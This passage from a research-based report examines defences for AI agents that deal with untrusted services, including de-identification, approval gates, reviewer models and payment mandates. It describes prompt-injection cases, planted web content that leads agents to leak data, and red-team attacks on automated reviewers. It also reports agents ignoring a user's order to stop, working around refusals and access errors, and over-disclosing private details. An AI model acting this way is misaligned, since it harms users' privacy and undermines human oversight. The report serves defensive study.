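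- **The tools are trustworthy.** The guarantees assume honest tool descriptions and tools that do what their developers claim. A WebMCP tool from an unfamiliar site breaks this assumption, because the stranger writes both the description and the code.
- **The user's approvals are sound.** If the user approves a harmful call, the software carries it out.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, reach a similar view of CaMeL. They credit it with fully protecting the agent's choice of actions and the flow of data into tool calls, but not with protecting against dishonest tools or biased judgement. To define sound judgement, they write J(q, d) for the agent's decision on request q after reading data d. Adding material δ that has no bearing on the right answer should leave the decision unchanged:

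J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d)

No policy on tool calls can ensure that an agent recommends the right option. An agent under CaMeL could still read planted reviews, rank the wrong insurer first and report that ranking without making a forbidden call. The user might then approve that insurer because her agent recommended it.

### When the task is to find a new service

These rules work best when the user or developer has already chosen whom the agent will deal with. An agent looking for a new service has to get the recipient's address from the web. The source of that address doesn't establish whether the company is honest, so the software blocks honest companies as well as fraudulent ones.

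Naming a company does not always solve the problem. In the delivery company example, the programmer chose the company, but the agent took the endpoint from the company's documentation. That documentation is also web content, so a strict policy would reject the endpoint. A developer can mark a company's site as trusted in advance, but only if they already know about the company.

Costa and colleagues partly get around this by limiting how much information an untrusted page can pass to the main model. The quarantined model can read the page in the main model's place and answer a question from a fixed set of options. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may let it influence an important action. This works for checking whether a page lists a price, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a quote service can be trusted with the user's data, because a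 dishonest page only needs to affect that one answer.

The remaining option is to involve the user. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish endorsing a text, which marks it as trusted, from approving a single action. In their example, a user who receives an email containing ten jobs can endorse it once instead of giving ten separate approvals. But endorsing the dental page would also endorse the line that calls for all five of the user's details, and the agent could then act on that line without further checks. For releasing private data, Kolluri and colleagues chose approval of individual tool calls, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The dental user would then decide whether to send one set of details to one company.

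## Removing identifying details before data is sent

When the dental user approves a disclosure, her risk depends on what the message contains. An age range and a region reveal far less about her than her name and dental history do. If software replaces specific details with vaguer ones before her agent sends the message, a dishonest or careless service has less to misuse.

### Ways of sharing less

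Data minimisation means using or sharing personal data only where a task requires it. Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, give the example of a social security number, which an agent needs for filing a user's taxes but not for buying her groceries. De-identification applies this principle by removing, replacing or coarsening the details that point to a person. The main methods are:

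- Redaction deletes a detail or blanks it out.
- A pseudonym stands in for a detail, such as "Customer 1" for a name. Anyone with the key, a list that matches pseudonyms to originals, can reverse the change.
- Coarsening makes a detail less exact, for example by turning a birth date into an age band.
- Substitution inserts a made-up value in the right format, such as a dummy email address, where a tool won't accept a blank.

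Agents may normally send anything in their context unless the model or an outside rule prevents it. Zharmagambetov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often agents leak private facts on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. In each of 246 tasks, they gave the agent chats or emails that mixed useful facts with private ones the task did not need. In one example, a user asked for a short comment approving a code change, and the agent also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Most agents leaked irrelevant private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks, although nobody was attacking them.

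When de-identification is the default, software removes identifying details from every outgoing message, and the agent sends an exact value only if the task requires it and the user has agreed. Mistakes are then easier to correct, because the agent can still send a needed detail that the software withheld, but nobody can take back a detail once it has been sent.

### From stored profile to outgoing request

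A de-identification pipeline can sit between an agent and its tools:

1. Software scans the outgoing message for details that identify the user or reveal something private.
2. It decides which of them the task needs, and how exactly.
3. It removes, replaces or coarsens the rest.
4. It stores the key to any pseudonyms on the user's device or in the developer's own system.
5. It sends the altered message.
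6. When the answer arrives, it puts the original details back before the user sees them.

The software should create a new pseudonym for each service, because two companies that both know a user as "Customer 1" could combine their records. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company sees the original details unless the software replaces them before the model reads them.

Software can recognise a phone number by its pattern, but it is harder to detect a phrase that reveals a secret without naming anyone. Li and Xu describe a weather query containing the address of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, which implies a diagnosis. Their system, ToolMinimize, keeps a list of such places and would replace the address with "New York, NY". Its basic version found only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a language-processing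 tool raised this to 73.9%.

For a rough dental quote, the pipeline might treat the user's profile like this:

| Stored detail | Method | What the service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | Pseudonym | "Customer 1" |
| Born 14 March 1988 | Coarsening | Aged 35 to 44 |
| Female | Redaction | Nothing |
| Full postcode | Coarsening | A region |
| Gum disease, and a root canal in 2025 at a named clinic | Redaction | Nothing |

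The service can return a price range for "Customer 1", and the software can replace that label with the customer's name when it displays the result. The price is still approximate because the service based it on an age band rather than an exact age.

The quote service's form might reject an age band and require a full birth date. Substituting a false date would get past the form, but it could produce a wrong price, or an invalid policy if the user later bought one based on the quote. It would be safer for the agent to report that this service gives no quote without a birth date, and to try another.

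### Keeping the web page out of the decision

The component that decides what the task needs should not read the web content that requests the data, because it might accept the dental page's claim that a quote requires all five details.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, tested how easily an outsider can change a model's judgment about what is appropriate to share. They gave agents invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a restaurant table, then had a third party request one personal detail. In some trials the request came with a false justification, such as a claim that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent answered truthfully.

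One remedy used a separate model, the minimiser, to select the relevant details from the user's task before the agent had any contact with the third party. The model that handled the conversation received only those details. A false justification could still fool that model, but it had much less to disclose.

| Model | Private details withheld, plain request | Withheld, false justification | Withheld, false justification, with minimiser | Useful details shared, false justification | Useful details shared, false justification, with minimiser |
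|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

These models are long out of date. Gemini Ultra also generated the labels for which details were appropriate, which probably inflated its own score. The method's drawback is that the minimiser sometimes withheld facts that the task needed.

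The minimiser also depends on a clear request. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a broad category of task, such as health or scheduling, the share of private details withheld from plain requests fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. A user who tells her agent to "sort out my insurance" would give it little basis for deciding which details to withhold.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, isolate the decision further. Their component receives only the user's stored data and fixed rules for the type of task, such as travel or insurance. It does not receive the agent's queries, because an outside company's messages might have influenced them.

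A component that never sees the service's request cannot learn from an honest company what a quote really requires. Li and Xu take that information from each tool's list of inputs instead. They score a tool call by adding up the private details in it:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no contract, which would include any service an agent has just discovered. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field and 1 if it does not. In the weather query, the cancer centre's name scores 4, its street address 3 and its ZIP code 3, for a total of 10. Replacing them with the city lowers the total to 0.

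The score is unreliable when a tool's author asks for more data than the task needs. If nobody has annotated a tool's inputs, ToolMinimize counts every required field as necessary. The dental service marks all five of its fields as required, so sending it the user's name and dental history would score 0. Li and Xu flag any tool that declares all its fields necessary, but an operator could avoid the flag by adding one optional field. Someone other than the service, such as the agent's developer, therefore needs to specify which details are necessary for each type of task.

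### How a few ordinary details identify someone

Removing a name may do little to hide a person's identity if the remaining details fit only one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together single out a large share of Americans.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 20,000 people live in one postcode, spread evenly over 80 birth years. The number of possible combinations of full birth date and sex is:

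80 years × 365 days × 2 sexes = 58,400

A resident is unique if none of the other 19,999 has her combination. Each of them has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing it, so the probability that she is unique is:

(1 − 1/58,400)¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.71

About 71% of residents therefore have a unique combination of these details. If the agent sends only the birth year, there are 160 combinations, and about 125 people share each one.

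| Details sent | Possible combinations | Average number of people in each | Share of people who are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, full birth date, sex | 58,400 | 0.34 | 71% |
| Postcode, birth month and year, sex | 1,920 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| Postcode, birth year, sex | 160 | 125 | Practically none |
| Region of a million people, ten-year age band | 8 | 125,000 | Practically none |

Real populations are less evenly spread across ages, so very old residents are easier to single out than these averages suggest. The size of the area matters even more. A full British postcode typically covers only a few dozen people, so birth year and sex alone could be enough to identify someone.

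A unique record does not necessarily identify a person. To put a name to it, the service needs another source that lists the same details beside names, such as a marketing database or a customer list.

Each additional fact shrinks the group of people who match. Suppose the dental user belongs to a group of 125 with the same postcode, birth year and sex, and has a condition that affects one person in a thousand. The chance that none of the other 124 has it is 0.999¹²⁴, or about 88%. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their system, which makes details less specific one at a time and does not calculate what they reveal together. A safer pipeline would check how many people match all the details combined, including any already sent to the same service.

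### Coarsening compared with withholding

Bagdasarian and colleagues' minimiser either passes a detail on in full or blocks it. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this is too crude, because an assistant often needs some version of a private fact. For example, a travel company has to know roughly where a trip starts, but not the traveller's home address.

In one benchmark, a user's assistant negotiates with an outside company's agent about travel, property or insurance. The outside agent tries to obtain private facts through questions that sound like ordinary business. One system tested on this benchmark coarsens the user's data and converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a price or a star rating, which strips out persuasive language. With GPT-5 as the assistant in travel negotiations, the two measures together cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 88.5% to 7.8%,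 while the average rating of the finished travel plans rose slightly, from 8.07 to 8.42. Across all three subjects, attack success fell from 84.7% to 10.2%.

The researchers also compared their system with an adapted version of the AirGapAgent minimiser. The table gives the share of travel attacks that obtained each kind of detail.

| Kind of detail | Pass or block | Coarsening and fixed fields |
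|---|---|---|
| Related to the task and useful for it | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related to the task but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated to the task | 64.6% | 0.0% |

Coarsening explains only part of this difference, because the minimiser ran without the conversion of incoming messages. Coarsening alone left GPT-5 with a 29.3% attack success rate in travel. That figure is more relevant to an agent that searches the web, because arbitrary web pages can't be reduced to a fixed set of fields, as Abdelnabi and colleagues accept. The comparison also used the two invented users whose conversations had supplied the rules, although protection was only slightly weaker for two others.

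Most of the remaining leaks came from rules that allowed too much detail. For example, the assistant might mention rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In insurance, a rule allowed the assistant to share recent claims, but the stored record also named the equipment involved and the exact amounts.

Free text like this may explain why Zharmagambetov and colleagues, unlike Bagdasarian and colleagues, found filtering ineffective. Both teams had a model filter the user's data before the agent began, but the data in the Zharmagambetov study consisted of long chats and emails, while the AirGapAgent profiles listed each fact separately. Telling the agent to protect privacy and reason about it step by step worked better, with little effect on task performance.

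Rewriting a whole request can preserve more of its usefulness than redacting it. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PAPILLON* on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. A small model under the user's control wrote a new request without the personal details and sent it to GPT-4o-mini. The small model then combined the reply with the original request. For a job application, GPT-4o-mini might receive only a request for a formal email about an operations post, with no name or employer.

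| What GPT-4o-mini received | Answers at least as good as ChatGPT's original | Personal details that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| The request with details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| The rewritten request | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Nothing (the small model answered alone) | 81.5% | 0% |

Sending rewritten requests did only four percentage points better than keeping everything local. Even that gain is uncertain, because another model judged the answers, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments only about two thirds of the time. For many requests, it might have been better to send nothing. An agent looking for insurance quotes has to send something, since only an insurer can give a price.

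### Forms that require more than the user supplied

Giving an agent only the necessary facts does not help if it can look up the rest. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Each agent received a summary with nearly everything the task required, but the form had a field the summary did not cover, such as an order number. The agent could find the answer in the user's account, calendar or files, which contained much more sensitive material. Polite guidance on the form suggested that extra information might prevent delays. The pages contained no hidden text and no commands to ignore earlier instructions.

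Across three agent programs, completed forms averaged 36.2% on a score for over-disclosure, where 100% means the form contained every kind of off-limits information. The forms also contained 38.6% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. In some job applications, models made up the missing email address instead of searching for it. When the agents had complete information and an ordinary form, they succeeded 83.3% of the time and disclosed nothing they shouldn't have.

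Explicit instructions about which sources to open and which fields to fill in reduced disclosure, but task success fell from 52.8% to 29.8%. A check at submission worked better. A separate model compared the completed form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents did not come from the summary. In tests of this check, the over-disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and task success stayed at 65%.

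However, the check never alters a required field, because the form would fail if the field were empty. As a result, some sensitive details got through. For example, GPT-5.4 filled a required work experience field with an employer's name and a job title that were missing from the summary. The quote service's form is the worst case for this check because every field is required. A stricter version could stop the submission whenever a required field contained something the user had not supplied for the task, but more tasks would go unfinished.

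### Bookings and purchases that need a real identity

Some tasks fail without an exact detail that is itself sensitive. An insurer, for example, cannot issue a policy to a placeholder such as "Customer 1". In Li and Xu's tests, ToolMinimize left the most private data in place in travel tasks, mainly because bookings needed passengers' names. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks on mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four involved maps, and ToolMinimize had removed the addresses that the user wanted directions to.

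Staged disclosure deals with many of these cases by releasing details only when the task reaches a point that requires them. For the dental user, the stages could be:

1. The agent compares published prices and sends nothing about her.
2. It sends an age band and a region to several services for rough quotes.
3. She chooses one insurer, and the agent sends it her birth date and the dental facts that affect the price.
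4. She decides to buy, and the insurer receives her name, address and payment.

Only one company would learn her name this way, though several might learn her age band. Abdelnabi and colleagues' rules similarly withhold a policy number until the user makes a claim. Bagdasarian and colleagues let the agent or the third party ask the user for a withheld detail when a task cannot continue without it, and she can then release only that detail. Their example is a doctor who needs to know about a patient's habits.

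If the user shares details in stages, fewer services receive them, but the last one may still be dishonest. A fraudulent service could offer a low estimate to reach the stage where it receives the user's name. Some honest insurers may also refuse to quote without full details, so the user might miss a good offer.

Contact details are easier to protect because a disposable email address can replace the real one. It forwards messages to the user's real address, and she can switch it off if a service sells it or sends spam. If each service gets a different address, companies cannot match their records by email. A service may still recognise her by other means, such as her IP address if the agent runs on her own computer.

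### Free text, secrets and payments

Free text can identify people through facts that a list of names and numbers would miss. A note about the dental user's treatment might mention that she chipped a tooth in a particular local race. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PAPILLON's tests covered mostly explicit details, such as names and companies, and that private facts like medical conditions are harder to extract. The safest approach is to send no free text and to answer specific questions, such as whether she has had a root canal in the past five years, by choosing from a short list of options. This also removes context that an insurer might legitimately need, so it suits a rough quote better than a final application.

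Passwords and secret keys need stricter treatment because they stop working if altered, and anyone who obtains an exact copy has the same access as the user. The agent's model should not receive them at all. Separate software can store a password and add it only to requests for the site it belongs to, so the model cannot copy it into another site's form.

If a service does need access, a narrowly scoped credential limits what it can do. The tool in PromptArmor's demonstration supposedly needed the user's cloud credentials to upload a picture. A temporary key that permitted one upload to one folder would have been enough, and a thief could have done almost nothing else with it. The user would still have to decide whether to give the tool any access, but a wrong decision would do much less harm.

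Removing identifying details does not prevent fraudulent payments. An agent could pay $3 for the fake licence that Zscaler found without revealing anything about its user. Payment credentials can also be limited, for example to a card number that works once, up to a fixed amount. A $5 limit would cap the loss, but the $3 payment would still go through.

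## Asking the user before the agent acts

Only the dental user can decide whether her agent may share her details with a company it has just found. An approval gate, a check outside the model that holds an action until the user agrees to it, lets her make that decision. Developers can build a dependable gate from ordinary software, but the protection also depends on the user noticing bad requests, and the available evidence suggests that people often miss them.

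### How an approval gate works

1. The model proposes a tool call, which includes the recipient and the data to send.
2. Software compares the call with a list of triggers. If none applies, the call runs.
3. If a trigger applies, the software stores the exact call and shows it to the user.
4. The user approves or refuses it.
5. After an approval, the software releases the stored call and nothing else. If the agent changes the recipient or any of the data, the software asks again.

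*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent program in which the model proposes actions and the surrounding application authorises them. The program's safeguards for irreversible effects include failing closed, meaning that an action does not run if a check fails.

The fifth step prevents "approval laundering", in which the agent takes a different action from the one the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the details in the approval prompt from a trusted record of the call, because the agent's description may be wrong.

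Telling a model to ask first protects the user less than a gate that blocks the action until the user approves it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop.

Training makes models ask more reliably. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. In eight tasks with a high risk of sharing private data by mistake, the agent never shared any without asking, but with so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high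 as 31% at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI has since replaced that agent's model. These tests also measured mistakes on ordinary tasks, whereas a planted page might persuade a model that the user has already agreed.

A refusal also has to cover every route to the same result. In a later test, OpenAI started each trial just after an automated reviewer had refused an agent's request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of trials, mostly by retrying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the agents instead met an access error or a similar warning in the working environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of those situations were low-stakes and that it had switched off outside safeguards. Even so, requiring approval to submit a web form gives little protection if the agent can send the same details with a terminal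 command.

### Which actions need approval

| Trigger | Example in the dental search | What the software can check |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | The first message to the quote service that contains user data | Whether the user or developer has approved this recipient before |
| Personal data leaving | Sending dental history to an insurer | Labels on stored data, or a scan of the outgoing message |
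| Payment | A fee for a detailed quote | The payee, the amount and whether payments will repeat |
| Irreversible change | Cancelling her existing policy | Whether the tool deletes, publishes or signs something |

When one action sets off several triggers, the software should combine them into one prompt. The agent need not ask before opening a public page if the developer already checks addresses, as OpenAI does with its link warning. A site's own "read-only" label is not a good reason to skip a prompt, since under Google's guidance for Chrome the site sets that label itself.

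Software professionals make similar distinctions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them about permission requests from agents and then surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, destructive actions or anything outside the task they had set.

### What the prompt should show

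A confirmation prompt that describes only the next action can hide what makes that action harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The user can see the problem only if the prompt shows that the file contains the full rows and that she asked for only totals to be sent.

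For an agent dealing with a discovered service, the prompt should show the recipient, the exact data, and whether the idea came from the user or a web page. A poor prompt for the dental search omits all three:

> Your assistant needs permission to continue getting your dental insurance quote. Allow?

A better one could look like this, with the real values in place of the brackets:

> **Send personal details to a company you have not used before?**
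>
> **You asked for:** "Dental insurance quotes"
>
> **Recipient:** quotes.example, found in today's search results
>
> **Details:** [full name]; born 14 March 1988; female; [full postcode]; gum disease; root canal in 2025 at [clinic]
>
> **Where the request came from:** The company's web page lists these details as required. You did not choose this company.
>
> **After sending:** The company will have a copy that you cannot take back.
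>
> Don't send | Ask for a rough quote using only my age band and region | Send everything

The software can fill in the recipient and details from the stored call. It needs a provenance record, such as the labels in FIDES, to show where the request came from. An option between allowing and refusing matters because a user with only those two choices may send everything just to get a price.

Misleading content can also affect what the user sees. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through an agent.

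### Whether better prompts help

Developers of phones and web browsers faced this problem earlier. Few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, according to research cited by Hossain and colleagues, and people often accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Some browser warning designs worked much better than others. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

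Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an agent's prompt matters. They assigned 20 volunteers to each of four kinds of prompt, and all 80 volunteers decided on 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user in the scenario had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
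| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the best prompt gave no apparent advantage: people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests under each of the last two prompts.

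Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, and this probably kept them alert.

### What acceptance rates reveal

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Anthropic infers that many people click through permission prompts without reading them.

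That may be true, but the acceptance rate alone can't show it, because nearly all the prompts may have concerned safe actions. If h is the share of prompts that are harmful, then:

overall acceptance = h × (acceptance of harmful requests) + (1 − h) × (acceptance of safe requests)

An overall acceptance rate of 97% doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, users would have that rate whether they refused every harmful request and accepted 97.1% of safe ones, or accepted every harmful request and 97.0% of safe ones. The comparison with plans doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests either, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

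Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

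Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may approve only because they are tired of being asked. A "don't ask again" button treats approvals this way. If the dental user clicked it after approving a dozen harmless requests, the agent could send her details to the quote service without asking her again.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

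Researchers need to know which requests are harmful to measure directly how often users accept them. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the reviewer had allowed. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

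The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so the study may underestimate how carefully people protect their own files. The fall over time is consistent with habituation, but people who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster or less careful than the others. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance.

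The testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, who caught 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt. The tasks differed, but a likely reason is that the testers saw one bad request among many routine ones. They also did not know what the study was measuring.

### Unrequested actions that look helpful

Users of shopping or travel agents are more likely to see a plausible action they didn't request than an obviously dangerous command. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day. Eleven were necessary for the day's assigned tasks, and the other seven were unrequested, though no attacker was involved.

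Participants used one of three systems. The first asked them to approve every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions without asking and requested approval for the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved.

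| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model was unsure | Asked under the user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

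Approving one of these actions was not necessarily a mistake, since a person shown a $12 insurance offer may decide to buy it. But a third to three fifths of these participants approved the insurance, and a fraudulent $12 fee could appear in the same kind of prompt.

People who wrote their own rules allowed the most unrequested actions. Part of the difference in the table is because they saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask", which left out those who had chosen "never". This doesn't explain the whole difference, since 60% of unrequested actions still went ahead when actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically are included. The three systems differed in several ways, so Yan could not isolate the cause. Yan also recruited some participants later for the third system alone, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

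Users can also supervise an agent by watching it continuously. On sensitive sites such as email, the 2025 ChatGPT agent had a Watch Mode that paused it if the user looked away from the conversation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that supervision helped people avoid manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page, where a better offer or a warning about the seller might be.

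### Letting another model review the action

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that the products tended either to prompt users often or to rely on automated review that users could not see into or control much. Anthropic has since moved further towards automation. In August it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

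Anthropic describes two layers of checks. One scans web pages and other tool results for signs of an injection and warns the agent. The other is a reviewer model that examines proposed actions before they run:

1. Software lets known safe actions through, such as reading files in the user's project.
2. For other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It receives neither web content nor the agent's explanations, so neither can persuade it.
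3. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking.
4. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case more carefully before deciding.
5. A blocked agent gets the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

One of the default rules blocks sending data to a service the user never specified, which closely matches the dental case. The reviewer would only need to recognise that the user named no company, and could do that without reading the quote page or deciding whether the company is honest.

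In Anthropic's tests, the complete reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, but it doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. "Sort out my insurance" could cause the same error in the dental case.

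Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the reviewer. After improvements, the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In a separate test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. OpenAI's automated reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models at the time. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so the test shows little about how much auto mode helps them. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model, and the test did not use either company's browser safeguards.

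Anthropic concedes that a person who already checks every action carefully may lose protection by switching to auto mode. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software settle the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to the user, with an explanation of what it couldn't establish. Their monitor, which tracks where files came from, reduced one test agent's unsafe actions from 52 to six in 120 hostile runs, without asking anyone. The agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

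### Every call or only new recipients

A gate on every call covers the most actions but wears out the user's attention. Apify recommended that users approve every action as one way to deal with prompt injection. The alternative below asks only before the agent first sends data to a new recipient. It rests on these assumptions:

- An agent makes 1,000 calls a month, and 20 of them send data to a new recipient.
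- Three quarters of harmful calls go to new recipients.
- Users catch 5% of harmful requests when they see prompts constantly and 17% when they see few, as Anthropic's testers did late and early in their sessions.
- A careful decision takes 33 seconds, the median with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study.

The share of harmful calls stopped is the chance that a harmful call triggers a prompt, multiplied by the chance that the user then refuses it.

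| | Gate on every call | Gate on new recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per month | 1,000 | 20 |
| Time needed for careful decisions | 9.2 hours | 11 minutes |
| Harmful calls that trigger a prompt | 100% | 75% |
| Harmful requests refused | 5% | 17% |
| Harmful calls stopped | 5% | 13% |

Under these assumptions, the narrower gate stops more harmful calls with a fiftieth of the prompts. It would still stop more as long as more than 29% of harmful calls went to new recipients, since 5% divided by 17% is 29%.

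Both results are poor, and a better prompt could matter more than the choice of gate. If users refused 76% of harmful requests, as they did with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, the narrower gate would stop 57% of harmful calls. That is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in the study were bad. The narrower gate also lets the remaining quarter of harmful calls through without a prompt, such as a deletion or a payment to a company the user has dealt with before. Adding the other triggers would cover many of these, but users would see a few more prompts.

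### Approval given in advance

Users can also avoid confirmation prompts by making some decisions in advance, for example by setting a spending limit, listing the services they trust, or signing a payment mandate, which is a digital record of what an agent may buy.

People seem reluctant to commit to general rules. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time over the 18 actions once the time spent setting them was counted. Asking is a reasonable choice for a category as broad as spending money, because the user cannot yet know what the agent will try to buy. But it postpones the decision to a time when she is busy with something else.

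Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a common way for agents, shops and payment companies to exchange signed payment mandates. In the original design, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular items at a particular price. A user who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as the type of product and a maximum price. The signature lets a shop or payment company check that the user agreed to those terms and that nobody has changed them since.

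The $3 fee for the fake software licence is a useful test, because it is small enough to fall within almost any limit.

| Approval in advance | Would the $3 payment go through? |
|---|---|
| Up to $5 per payment | Yes |
| Up to $20 a month in total | Yes, and up to five more like it |
| Only sellers on a list | No, unless the list contains the seller |
| Signed mandate for "software needed for this project, up to $5" | Probably, because the purchase appears to fit the terms |
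| Signed mandate for a named product from a named seller | No |
| Signed mandate for this exact purchase | Only if the user signs it when asked |

A spending limit doesn't show whether the user wanted the purchase. A $5 limit on each payment doesn't control the total either, since a hundred $3 payments come to $300. The list has to name the seller, not the payment processor. The fake licence page accepted cards through Stripe, so a rule that allowed Stripe payments would have let the payment through.

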